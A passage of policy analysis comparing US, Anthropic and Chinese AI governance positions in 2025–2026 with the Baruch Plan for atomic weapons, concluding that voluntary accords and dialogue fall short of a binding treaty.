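In his 2026 appeal, Guerreschi names no serving minister or head of government who called for a Baruch Plan for AI, though the Coalition would have good reason to publicize one. The closest to an official on his list is Hogarth. According to an earlier Coalition account, Hogarth spoke about the plan in 2018, five years before the British government appointed him to lead its work on AI safety.

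American policy was already moving the other way before the autumn of 2026. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI. In May, according to Ferguson, Trump postponed an order on reviewing new models because he thought it might hinder America's lead over China. The version he signed on 2 June asks some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary government review 30 days before release.

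Anthropic, whose co-founder Clark is named first in many accounts of support for a Baruch Plan for AI, also wanted to protect the United States' lead over China. In May 2026 it urged the country to "lock in" an advantage of 12 to 24 months. Its chief executive, Amodei, called for slower development in September, which is compatible with wanting to keep that lead. Baruch's original plan, by contrast, would eventually have required the United States to give up its lead in atomic weapons.

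China has gone further in proposing institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. As Dodge and Hochberg describe them, the proposals cover international cooperation, shared technology and common frameworks. These resemble the Baruch Plan's promotion of peaceful uses, but the description does not include international ownership of dangerous work or penalties.

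In the autumn of 2026 Trump rejected guardrails on AI, and the White House accord with leading AI companies was voluntary. The United States and China also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Campaigners want a binding treaty that prevents superintelligence. A voluntary accord lacks the penalties Baruch considered essential, and one between a government and its own companies binds no one else. The dialogue at least involves the two governments whose consent a treaty would need, but it commits neither to accept inspections or limits on training.
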